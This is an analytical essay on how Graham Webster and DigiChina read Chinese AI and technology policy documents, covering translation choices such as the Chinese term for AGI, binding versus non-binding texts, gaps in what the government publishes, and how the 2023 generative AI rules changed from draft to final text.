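# Graham Webster on reading Chinese policy documents: translation, drafts and institutional context

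## Who Graham Webster is and what his approach assumes

Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford University who works on Chinese technology policy and US-China relations. He is editor-in-chief of the DigiChina Project, a network of specialists who translate into English and explain official Chinese texts on digital technology, many of them about artificial intelligence. A slogan, a draft rule and a law in force can look similar in translation, but only the law is binding, and much of Webster's work is telling readers which one they are reading.

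Webster (2018), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, set out five principles for analysing Chinese policy, which is the closest he comes to stating his method. Any fuller account is a reconstruction from his introductions to translations, his interviews and his editorial choices. The readings that other specialists publish in DigiChina's forums are not evidence of his own.

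### From dialogues to documents

Webster reported on technology from Beijing for CNET News before he turned to policy. From 2012 to 2017, he was responsible for the Track II dialogues between the United States and China at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, according to *Graham Webster*, a profile from CISAC, the Stanford centre where he now works. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials from two countries meet to work on problems between them. Both jobs gave him sources on China besides documents. In 2018, citing first-hand experience of such meetings, he told the commission that Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had intensified Chinese worries about depending on foreign technology.

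DigiChina began around 2017 as an informal effort. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster recalled that people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to others who didn't know Chinese or lacked the background. The project was first based at New America, a US think tank, with Webster as cofounder and coordinating editor, and he brought it to Stanford in 2019. Another cofounder, Rogier Creemers, teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands. By the time of the interview, around the 2020 US election, more than 40 people had contributed, including professors, students and industry analysts, and the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses.

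In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, Hwang announced an early grant of $250,000 to DigiChina, arguing that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum", without access to what the Chinese government had published. Webster says he wants to get readers past phrases such as "AI arms race" and "decoupling", which he thinks tend to prejudge how many separate developments will turn out. DigiChina's translations also circulate outside universities. *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force collection from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, reposts its translation of China's 2017 AI plan.

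Webster told Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that translation had become "a little less important" to DigiChina in recent years, and that the project still published periodic reports on subjects such as cross-border data flows. The project's newsletter is consistent with this account, as it announced a translation of China's draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, while the issues from 2024 and early 2025 contain reports, essays and a forum of eight specialists on a speech by Xi Jinping.

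### Kinds of text, and which of them bind

One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) said there were dozens of Chinese regulatory documents on generative AI, "binding and nonbinding". The first step in telling which are binding is to identify the type of document.

| Type | Who issues it | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Cybersecurity Law, in effect since June 2017 | Everyone within its scope, companies included |
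| State Council regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations on critical information infrastructure, 2021 | The same, subject to the laws above it |
| Departmental measures | One or more government departments | Generative AI Measures, July 2023 | The same, subject to laws and State Council regulations |
| Technical standard | A standards committee | Personal Information Security Specification | Nobody, in this case; some other standards are mandatory |
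| Plan | State Council or a ministry | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Officials, whose work it directs; it creates no legal duty for companies |
| Diplomatic initiative | Usually the foreign ministry | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody |
| Scholars' draft | Academics | Model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, August 2023 | Nobody |

China has no general AI law. Its AI rules are based on what Webster calls "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the same three laws as the basis for the 2026 rules on AI agents and companion services. A reader who reads only documents with "AI" in the title will therefore miss some of the rules that apply to AI companies, such as the ban on using customers' personal data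 to set individual prices.

Chinese authorities often publish a law, regulation or set of measures first as a draft, and companies, members of the public and others can comment on it, often for about a month. The draft is not binding and may change a good deal before the final version takes effect. For AI, the issuing body is often the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, which is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission.

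The table's last column oversimplifies technical standards. The Personal Information Security Specification comes from Technical Committee 260, a standards body under the CAC, and Webster described it in 2018 as "nonbinding but authoritative". It adds detail to five articles of the Cybersecurity Law and defines personal information more fully. A company may lawfully ignore it, but must then guess what those five articles require.

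Webster told Hendrix that the 2025 action plan, a diplomatic initiative, was written in "pretty fluffy language", did not commit the Chinese government to anything specific and was released without other governments' signatures. He still thought it might indicate what Chinese diplomats would try to do over the next few years.

Scholars' drafts are probably the easiest to misread, because their numbered articles make them look like law. Webster explains in his introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on the Academy of Social Sciences text that such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislative work and sometimes lead nowhere. He gives the example of a privacy law that scholars drafted in 2005 at the request of a government office. The effort stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021. A ChinaFile contributor describes a later draft of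 the same law that fared better. Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led that expert draft in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process, and the enacted law bears some similarity to it. By June 2026 three scholars' drafts of an AI law were in circulation. The same contributor called their prospects uncertain but expected them to shape narrower rules.

### The 2018 testimony

Webster appeared before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, on June 8, 2018. The hearing was about American responses to Chinese "market distortions", so he was addressing people who wanted to know what to do about Chinese industrial policy, and half of the testimony consists of recommendations and business risks. He opened with five general principles:

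1. China's effort to build a more independent technology base is broad and deep, and nobody will halt it.
2. Chinese plans express ambitions, which are not always what their drafters expect to happen.
3. Formal laws and regulations operate alongside more opaque politics.
4. Chinese regulators and leaders respond to events abroad, including American behaviour.
5. The Chinese government is far from monolithic.

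The points about technological independence and foreign events are claims about Chinese policy that someone could accept without reading any Chinese documents. The other three are advice to readers to discount a plan's targets, look beyond a law's text to its enforcement, and ask which part of the government is speaking.

He then sorted Chinese digital policy into three layers. The top layer is national ambitions, which he illustrated with the slogan of building China into a "cyber superpower". He took its meaning from a September 2017 article in *Qiushi*, a Party journal, by a study group at the CAC. The article divides the goal into four areas: managing online content, ensuring cybersecurity, building a domestic internet industry and gaining influence over how the world governs the internet. Webster inferred that the slogan implies general parity with any other national power, and noted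 that only 55.8 percent of China's population was online at the end of 2017.

Development plans and initiatives make up the middle layer. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that most alarmed Washington at the time, channels funding and sets targets for domestic content. Webster took the plan seriously, but he advised the commission to study its effects on actual industries, because high-tech targets set more than a few years ahead are rarely based on realistic estimates. He also warned that foreign pressure against such a visible plan would probably make China more determined to keep it.

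The bottom layer is policies, the laws and rules that companies meet in practice, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Article 37 of that law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store personal information and other important data inside mainland China. The law names sectors such as power, finance and water, but does not make clear exactly who those operators are. A draft regulation of July 2017 added news media, healthcare, cloud computing and big data, and left sectoral regulators to define the category in their own fields. Webster thought its possible reach "practically limitless". He argued that regulators can use loose definitions to help or hurt whomever they choose.

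One example was a dispute over the Chinese government edition of Windows 10, which Microsoft had built with a Chinese partner. Days after the law took effect, Ni Guangnan, a senior engineer who had long campaigned for a Chinese operating system, called on government customers to stop buying it until it had passed a new security review that included its full source code. A few days later, Wang Jun, an engineer at a testing body likely to take part in such reviews, defended Microsoft's approach. The law's wording could not settle the dispute, but both men had argued publicly in Chinese, and Webster and his colleagues translated their arguments.

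### The premise, and the case against it

In a Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview, Webster said that anyone who reads Chinese has access to a great deal of public material on what the Chinese government is thinking and planning. He was responding to a view he often met in Washington, that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because "It's all a secret."

Some of that material is surprisingly frank. In September 2017, the United States challenged China's rules on cross-border data transfers at the World Trade Organization. A Chinese government social media account posted in response that two key documents were still under revision, that "controversy and compromise" remained unresolved, and that interested parties would keep pressing their own interpretations. Webster took this to mean that lobbying over the details was continuing, and nine months later he saw no sign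 that it had ended. In a less frank example from June 3, 2026, the CAC's legal bureau published its reasons for newly finalised rules on human-like AI services, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026). Such a text is useful because it gives the CAC's case for its own rules, but the agency may have other reasons that it did not publish.

One objection to the premise is that the decisions that matter happen behind closed doors. Another, for which there are now figures, is that even the written record has gaps, and that they are growing.

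Brussee (2024), in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy*, collected about 310,000 documents from more than 80 official websites to find out what was missing. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so a gap in the public numbers shows that a document has been withheld. For the State Council's highest-ranking series, the share made public peaked at 88 percent in 2018 and fell to 54.5 percent in 2022. Brussee also checked whether the documents cited by title in public documents were themselves public. Measures, regulations and plans tended to be available, while internal reports and requests for approval did not. Documents on transport and pensions were more often public than documents on "science and technology", "data" and "strategy", which makes AI policy harder to study.

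Two years on, nearly 20 percent of the links Brussee sampled no longer worked, but only about 1.9 percent of all the links failed because of deliberate removal. About half of the failures came from websites that would not load, and most of the rest came from site redesigns that broke the links.

Brussee and von Carnap (2024), in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that restrictions seem to be growing fastest in technology policy. They also note that China's disclosure rules cover administrative bodies but not Party organs such as the CAC, so the regulator most important to DigiChina's work has no general duty to disclose. The CAC publishes its binding rules anyway, presumably because companies cannot follow rules they have not seen, and Brussee and von Carnap agree that laws and regulations remain relatively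 transparent. They expect a more "curated" supply, in which many of the texts that remain public are there because they serve a political interest.

Neither of Brussee's tests can detect a closed-door decision that produced no numbered document and no citation elsewhere. Outsiders sometimes learn from leaks how much was missing. ChinaFile used leaked documents to report on the success of China's crackdown on VPNs, tools for getting around online censorship, after outside observers had found it increasingly hard to estimate how many people were using them.

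Webster concedes part of this. When he replied to the Washington sceptics, he also granted that China's political system is "often opaque", and in his 2018 testimony he said the full story lies in how published rules combine with enforcement and with informal arrangements between companies and officials. He does not treat written law as a limit on state power either. He told the podcast ChinaTalk that if the government wanted data from Huawei, it would not need a particular legal provision to get it.

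This is enough to answer the claim that everything is secret. It also holds up well for binding rules, the kind of text that Brussee's figures show to be most reliably public. It does less for the other half of his premise, the part about what the government is thinking and planning, because that is where documents have been going missing, and a general admission of opacity gives a reader no help in judging which silences matter. The concession is also older than the worst of the decline. Brussee's own remedies are to favour document types with steady disclosure, to combine texts with other kinds of research, and to keep archives outside China. DigiChina was already planning something close to the last of these in 2020, a database of originals alongside translations. (Brussee works at Leiden and thanks Creemers, DigiChina's cofounder, for comments, so this is criticism from near neighbours.)

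None of those remedies can recover a text that was never released. The best-known case is China's five-year plan for science, technology and innovation for 2021 to 2025. Local documents refer to the plan, so a careful reader of public sources can tell that it exists. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had still not published it when Brussee and von Carnap wrote in 2024, so anyone relying on public texts could not learn what it said, however good their Chinese.

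## Translated terms, slogans and plans

Most foreign readers see China's published documents only in translation, and the choice of one English word can determine what they think a document means. Webster's clearest example is the Chinese term for "AGI".

### The Chinese term for AGI

In English, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Some people expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The usual Chinese equivalent is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Webster told Hendrix in 2025 translates back into English as "general purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese term distinguishes systems built for one job from those useful for many, including jobs nobody planned for. By that standard, a present-day chatbot may already qualify. In his view, the term lacks the idea of a threshold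 after which everything changes. He calls the AI beyond that threshold the "Everything Machine" or the "God Machine".

According to Webster, the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, wants to build superintelligence. But views in China vary so much that a reader can't assume a given text is about superintelligence, and has to ask what the writer meant.

A sentence in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, shows how much depends on this. It encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, such as agents and "embodied" AI for robots, and its last clause has two possible translations:

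- "explore development paths for general-purpose AI"
- "explore development paths for artificial general intelligence"

The first version makes the clause one more item in a list of research topics, but a reader who takes the second to mean superintelligence will conclude that the Chinese state has decided to pursue the most consequential technology in history. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, read it the second way. Its author noticed that a 140-page document gave the subject less than half a sentence, and concluded that the drafters probably didn't understand what AGI was. The brevity is much less puzzling if they meant general-purpose AI. One person replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and another reply called it "genuinely ambiguous".

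Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report from the state news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence", so foreign readers are not solely to blame for that wording. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, which Webster co-edited, the writer Johanna Costigan chose "general-purpose AI". She noted that the government's 2026 work report did not mention the subject, and inferred that Beijing regards it as a longer-term goal.

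Specialists disagree about the term too. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Pei Wang, who proposed the Chinese term, meant the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Yet the same centre published a translation of an essay by Zhu, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, with a translator's note defending "general purpose AI" on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition.

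The bracketed "AGI" is evidence against a clean distinction, although a writer can use the English initials and still mean a useful all-round system. Public spending is also inconclusive. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) presents a detailed case that the Party wants AGI in the strong sense. It cites a Beijing research institute, founded in 2020, whose work on agents with core human cognitive abilities does sound like AGI. But it also cites a 2023 competition in Anhui province, with subsidies for some winning projects, whose subject was "innovation applications" of the technology, which sounds more like general-purpose AI. Webster's advice to ask what each writer means therefore looks sounder than any fixed translation, including his own.

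In September 2026, an American text created the opposite problem. After a state visit, the US summary of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi used "super intelligence" where readers expected "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the presidents had agreed to call AI by that name. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) was more reserved. A foreign ministry spokesperson said politely that China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could keep talking "to seek consensus", which was not a promise to use the term.

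### "Cyber superpower"

The slogan *wangluo qiangguo*, literally "network strong country", became prominent in early 2014, when Xi chaired the first meeting of a new Party group on cybersecurity. Webster and five co-authors discussed its translation in a 2018 entry for DigiChina's *Lexicon*. They generally preferred "cyber superpower" because it conveys the scale of the ambition and the suggestion, in many uses of the phrase, that only the United States has this status today.

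They also gave reasons against their own choice. Chinese has a separate word for a superpower in the Cold War sense, *chaoji daguo*. Officials have attached *qiangguo* to many other fields, including steel, branding and soccer, where it does not suggest rival nuclear blocs. A 2016 commentary referred to Western cyber *qiangguo* "such as the United States", which implies that there are several.

"Cyber great power" avoids the Cold War associations. It also fits an official contrast between a *daguo*, a big country, and a *qiangguo*, a strong one. In 2014, China's leaders thought their country was a *daguo* because of its huge number of internet users, but relied too much on foreign technology to be a *qiangguo*. However, several great powers can exist at once, and China was arguably already one, so this translation can make an ambition sound like a description of the present. The authors rejected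 "strong cyber country" as too weak. They kept "cyber", a word they would normally avoid, because *wangluo* is just as vague.

Other translators have chosen different renderings. China Media Project puts its own in the title of *Strong Cyber Power*. A translator in ATA's *Translating qiangguo into English* at first followed DigiChina in choosing "superpower", reasoning that English speakers use the word loosely, as when they call Jamaica a track and field superpower. That partly answers the Cold War objection, but a member of Congress at a hearing on Chinese industrial policy is unlikely to understand the word that way.

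The slogan is mainly for use at home. Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues (2021), in *China as a "Cyber Great Power"*, found it in the title of almost every major speech on networks that Xi had given to a domestic audience since 2014, but rarely in messages to foreigners, so people who rely on China's own English-language material will seldom see it. It is still in use. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Mei Danowski listed five "superpowers" that the new five-year plan aims to build: cyber, manufacturing, quality, aerospace and transportation. "Quality superpower" is strange English, which illustrates the lexicon authors' worry that their translation would not suit related slogans.

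### "Secure and controllable"

China's 2025 plan for global AI governance favours open source but also repeats a stock regulatory phrase about keeping technology "secure and controllable". Webster told Hendrix that he could not make sense of the combination. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies or stop people from altering them.

The combination is at least eight years older than he implied. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the New Generation AI Development Plan, which Webster helped translate, lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of four basic principles, and the drafters also wanted development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

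In his 2018 testimony, Webster traced "secure and controllable" to Chinese worries about eight American companies, including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, whose products were everywhere in China's networks. Control in this sense means not depending on a foreign supplier. Open source helps with that because no supplier can withdraw it, so control and open source contradict each other less than they seem to.

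The word "controllable" has since acquired other senses. According to Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), it expressed a vague idea of state or sovereign control over AI technology in the 2010s. From the early 2020s, Chinese texts also referred explicitly to humans losing control of AI, and more recently to industrial systems going wrong. The other half of the phrase, *anquan*, can mean either "safe" or "secure", and official translators switch between them. Controllability does conflict with open source if the worry is misuse or loss of human control. Webster noted in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to know at what point a model should stop being open.

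In his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi encouraged open source in a single line and, in the next paragraph, said AI must be secure, controllable and "always under human control". Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open models.

### Plans as ambitions

Translation matters less for a plan's numerical targets, but they can mislead in other ways. Webster added to his 2018 warning about distant targets, saying that the people who drafted the 2017 AI plan knew changes in technology or markets might alter what counted as success. Large budgets are also a poor guide, because top-down research may be less efficient than market-based work elsewhere. Even Made in China 2025 had to start from the industries China already had. Webster concluded that analysts should know the plans but spend more of their time on "concrete events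 and achievements".

He had already read the AI plan this way when it came out. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) includes three short analyses by the plan's translators, one of them by Webster and Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group. The two concluded that the plan served the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to gain a new office to promote the plan. They doubted that officials would lead China's AI development, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They expected momentum in the private sector to put China among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, and thought the plan itself might not be decisive.

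Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with some phrases included only to placate rival agencies. He also warned against dismissing it, because drafting such a document uses up political capital and substantial funding would follow. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, an implementation office was already in place by September 2017, led by the science ministry and with 15 other agencies taking part.

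### The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

China's foreign ministry released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, during that year's World AI Conference, which Webster attended. The plan is a diplomatic text with no production targets to check, so he compared it with its predecessors. He told Hendrix that much of it was familiar from earlier Chinese initiatives on data security and cybersecurity, including respect for each state's sovereignty. Solidarity with developing countries and the central place of the United Nations were also long-standing positions. He gave a high-minded reason for China's attachment to the UN, that every country belongs to it, and a hard-nosed one, that China has a veto in the Security Council.

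Two things seemed newer to Webster. The drafters were slightly more specific about mechanisms, such as a global platform for sharing data, and they proposed "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies and other non-government groups have a role. Chinese diplomats had traditionally wanted "multilateral" internet governance, meaning governments only, and in 2018 Webster had described their campaign against the multi-stakeholder model that Washington favoured. Only someone who knows the older texts would notice the change of adjective. It may not last, since Xi called for "true multilateralism" in his 2026 speech, as translated in Sheehan's annotated version, and did not use the newer term.

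Webster called a lot of the plan "vibes-based". He said that someone who read it alone would miss the nuances of what Chinese diplomats had been saying for 15 years, but would still get "a pretty good idea" of what some of the other documents contain. A reader short of time can therefore learn something from the plan alone, but would probably miss the adjective and would need to look elsewhere for China's binding domestic AI rules.

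His guess that the text might point to later diplomacy has held up so far. In July 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi said a vision from one year earlier had become reality. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. Sheehan suspects China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because its economy has slowed and government revenue is shrinking.

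### How plans move money and careers

A plan can change what people do even if nobody believes its targets. Sheehan points out that people across the Chinese system will use Xi's words to advance their own goals, from regulatory fights to major grant applications. A vague phrase may help them, since they can claim that more projects fit it.

Officials writing policy documents borrow authority in the same way. In DigiChina's *Translation* of an industry ministry plan for 2018 to 2020, the ministry justifies its programme as a way to implement both Made in China 2025 and the 2017 AI plan, and to build a manufacturing and cyber superpower. Creemers argued in The Wire China that foreigners ignore such documents "at our peril". He wrote that plans offer businesses and local governments dozens of things to take up, and signal that subsidies or public purchasing will create the first customers.

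The effect of five-year plans on officials' careers is harder to document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina newsletter, 2026) describes the plans as shaping budgets and bureaucratic incentives for years. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post said that the plans' priorities usually affect the promotion of provincial leaders, but gave no evidence.

Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to DigiChina's 2026 forum, cited a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent advantage when the government compares bids. He also wrote that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had adapted its models to Chinese chips before the new five-year plan was final, because public-sector contracts in effect required it.

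In his 2018 testimony, Webster called plans "unifying principles" around which existing and newly encouraged efforts could rally, so he and Sheehan largely agree about how plans work. But if companies act before a plan is final, an analyst who waits for market results will be late. Subsidies and purchasing rules are also concrete events, though, and they appear much sooner than market results.

### Did calling the 2017 plan aspirational underrate it?

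The 2017 AI plan set targets for three dates, as DigiChina's translation shows.

| Target | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry, yuan | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries, yuan | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Standing in the world | In step with advanced levels | Some technologies world-leading | Primary AI innovation centre |

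Xi said in July 2026 that China's "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. Sheehan notes that China is claiming to have more than doubled the 2017 plan's target for 2025. The figure also matches the target for 2030, four years early. However, it comes from the government, and a broader definition could explain part of the gap, since "smart economy" may cover more than the 2017 drafters meant by the core AI industry. Officials have been less optimistic about related industries. In March 2026, according to aisafetychina, the head of China's planning agency cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same number as in the 2017 plan.

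The technology is also stronger than a sceptical reader in 2017 would have expected. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, Kynge (2026) writes that Chinese models are catching up with American rivals, and China's premier said in March 2026 that Chinese models were leading the global open-source ecosystem. Chips are the weak point. The 2017 drafters admitted that China lacked high-end chips, and nine years later Triolo found that the new five-year plan still sought "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same forum, thought American export controls had pushed the planners to get more out of the hardware China already has.

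Webster was right that the distant numbers were not realistic assessments, but the best-known one seems to have been too low, so anyone who took "aspirational" to mean "likely to fall short" was misled. The same has happened with energy. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the forum that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver", and that the country had added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years. In 2018, Webster also warned that Chinese companies often lagged well behind global leaders and would not easily overcome their problems with talent, intellectual property and specialised manufacturing. His warning has held for advanced chips, but much less for AI models.

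This evidence doesn't settle whether the plan caused the growth. DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies, which is consistent with Triolo and Webster's 2017 analysis, but Sun's examples suggest that the state made some of their choices cheaper. Made in China 2025 is even harder to judge because it covered many industries, and each would have to be assessed separately. Its deadline has passed, and the new five-year plan still lists a "manufacturing superpower" as something China has yet to finish building.

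## Drafts, public comment and final texts

A draft rule has no more legal force than a plan, but it is meant to become binding, often within months. Companies start preparing for it before they know what the final version will require, and foreign readers are tempted to treat it as settled Chinese policy.

### How a draft reaches the public

Since 2018, the State Council has required public comment on virtually all major new regulations. The CAC had started by 2016, according to Brussee (2026) in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*. Officials have usually finished their internal discussions by the time a draft appears. Anyone, including foreign companies, can comment by email or letter to the responsible office, and can also use a Ministry of Justice website for legislative documents.

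After that, outsiders see very little. The CAC doesn't publish the comments and has no regular way of discussing them with the people who sent them. It usually holds only one round of public comment. It also holds closed-door meetings with selected companies and experts, which may matter more than the public comments. The CAC has never invited comment on its policy documents or on anything it issues as a Party office.

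A draft shows what problem the regulator wants to address, which legal tools it has chosen and how strict it was initially willing to be. It gives few clues about which clauses other ministries dislike. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what changed, but not who asked for the change.

### The Generative AI Measures

The CAC published its draft on April 11, 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until May 10. Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC approved the final version internally on May 23. The final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is dated July 10. The CAC posted it on July 13, and it took effect on August 15. If the published text is the one approved in May, officials either revised the draft in the 13 days after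 comments closed or began before then. The CAC may have waited until July for six other agencies to sign.

The table compares the draft and final texts. The draft is from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation that Webster edited. The final text is from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a database copy of a translation by China Law Translate.

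| Provision | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; explicitly excludes research and internal use |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
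| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| User identity | Providers must require users' real identity information | No such clause; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine; regulators can still suspend a service |
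| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

A reader who relied only on the draft would have concluded that a Chinese chatbot company broke the rules whenever its product made something up. Nobody knew how to build a chatbot that never did, and it was unclear what counted as true. Brussee borrows an example from Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, who points out that a drawing of a dragon is accurate as folklore but not as zoology. The final text calls for an effort to make output accurate rather than a guarantee, and it makes the same change for training data.

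The final text was more lenient in other ways too. The draft gave providers three months to prevent a model from repeating banned content, by retraining it or similar means, but the final version has no such deadline. Officials also dropped a ban on profiling users based on what they typed, which helped companies at their users' expense. But they added a requirement that providers report illegal content to the authorities, and a provision that lets the CAC ask other agencies to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

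The final text kept much of the draft. Providers still had to uphold "Core Socialist Values", label generated images and video, and take responsibility for content as its producers. They also had to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments, but only if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most of these requirements came from earlier regulations, while the ones that officials weakened most, such as the requirement to guarantee truth, were largely new. A reader in April could reasonably have thought the borrowed clauses more likely to survive. The real-name requirement was an exception. The draft took it from the Cybersecurity Law, but the final text left it out. That law remained in force, so the deletion may have changed less than it seems to.

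The change in scope may also be smaller than it appears in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to research and development and, separately, to public services. The Chinese sentence can be read more narrowly, as covering anyone who develops or uses generative AI products *to provide* services to the public. On that reading, the final text mostly clarified what the drafters had meant. Brussee treats the exclusion of research as the reversal of a core principle, which is too strong if the narrower reading is right.

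### What the specialists expected

In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum published that April, Webster introduced the draft by giving the comment deadline, linking to the full translation and describing what the rules "would" do "as drafted". He did not predict what the final text would say.

Brussee correctly remarks that none of the ten other contributors to the forum explicitly raised the possibility of a significant overhaul, but at least two of them did not take the draft as final. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed to a clause that made companies responsible for all content generated through their programming interfaces, even when another company had built the app. She wondered whether it would remain "intact throughout the comment and review process". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, began a warning about the accuracy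 requirement with "If enacted without revisions".

Chen's clause changed, but Toner's largely survived. The final definition of a provider still includes companies that offer generative AI through programming interfaces. Toner also noticed that the draft mentioned research in its second article but addressed only providers after that, and she asked whether later drafts would add rules for earlier stages of development. Instead, the final text excluded research that did not lead to a public service.

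Both knew that the draft might change, which was clear from the words "Draft for Comment" in its title. Predicting how it would change was much harder, and nobody in the forum really tried. Toner thought the training-data clause would most likely leave Chinese developers struggling to assemble enough data. That was a sensible forecast, but officials later weakened the clause.

Webster's questions may be part of the problem. He asked the contributors what the draft meant for China's AI market, whether companies could comply and still offer compelling services, and what it added to existing rules. All three questions are about the effects of the draft as written. He could also have asked which clauses companies or other ministries were likely to oppose. His 2018 principle that the Chinese government is far from monolithic was a good reason to ask.

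### Scholars' drafts and the AI Law

In August 2023, Webster wrote that the government had drafted, "significantly" revised and finally implemented its generative AI rules. He wrote this in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), where he introduced a much more tentative text, a model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The State Council had announced that it would work towards an AI law. Scholars led by Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for research on cyber and information law, wrote the model. In an explanatory note, they described it as a reference for legislators and promised a version 2.0.

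Webster called the draft's link to any eventual law "uncertain". He presented it as an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the task, which could be true even if legislators ignored them. One contributor, Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI, took a similar view and focused on the draft's structure. Its main mechanism was a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit, though the draft didn't specify how officials would compile the list.

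Webster's comparison with the 2005 privacy-law draft came from a DigiChina interview with Zhou Hanhua, a scholar at the same academy who had worked on it. When officials returned to the subject in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the draft was no longer suitable. That is a pessimistic precedent for scholars' influence, and the 2019 expert draft of the same law, which had more effect, is a more encouraging one. But the 2005 draft shows a risk that is greater for AI, which is that a good draft can become outdated before officials take it up.

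Three years later, China still has no AI law, and official statements show how slowly the work has moved:

- In March 2026, the head of the national legislature promised to step up *research* on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).
- In May, the State Council's agenda for the year included accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported.
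- On November 3, an official at China's planning agency again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

The wording became more urgent between March and May, but none of these statements included a date for a bill. Three days after the last statement, the legislature's standing committee closed a session at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities and other subjects, but no AI law (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

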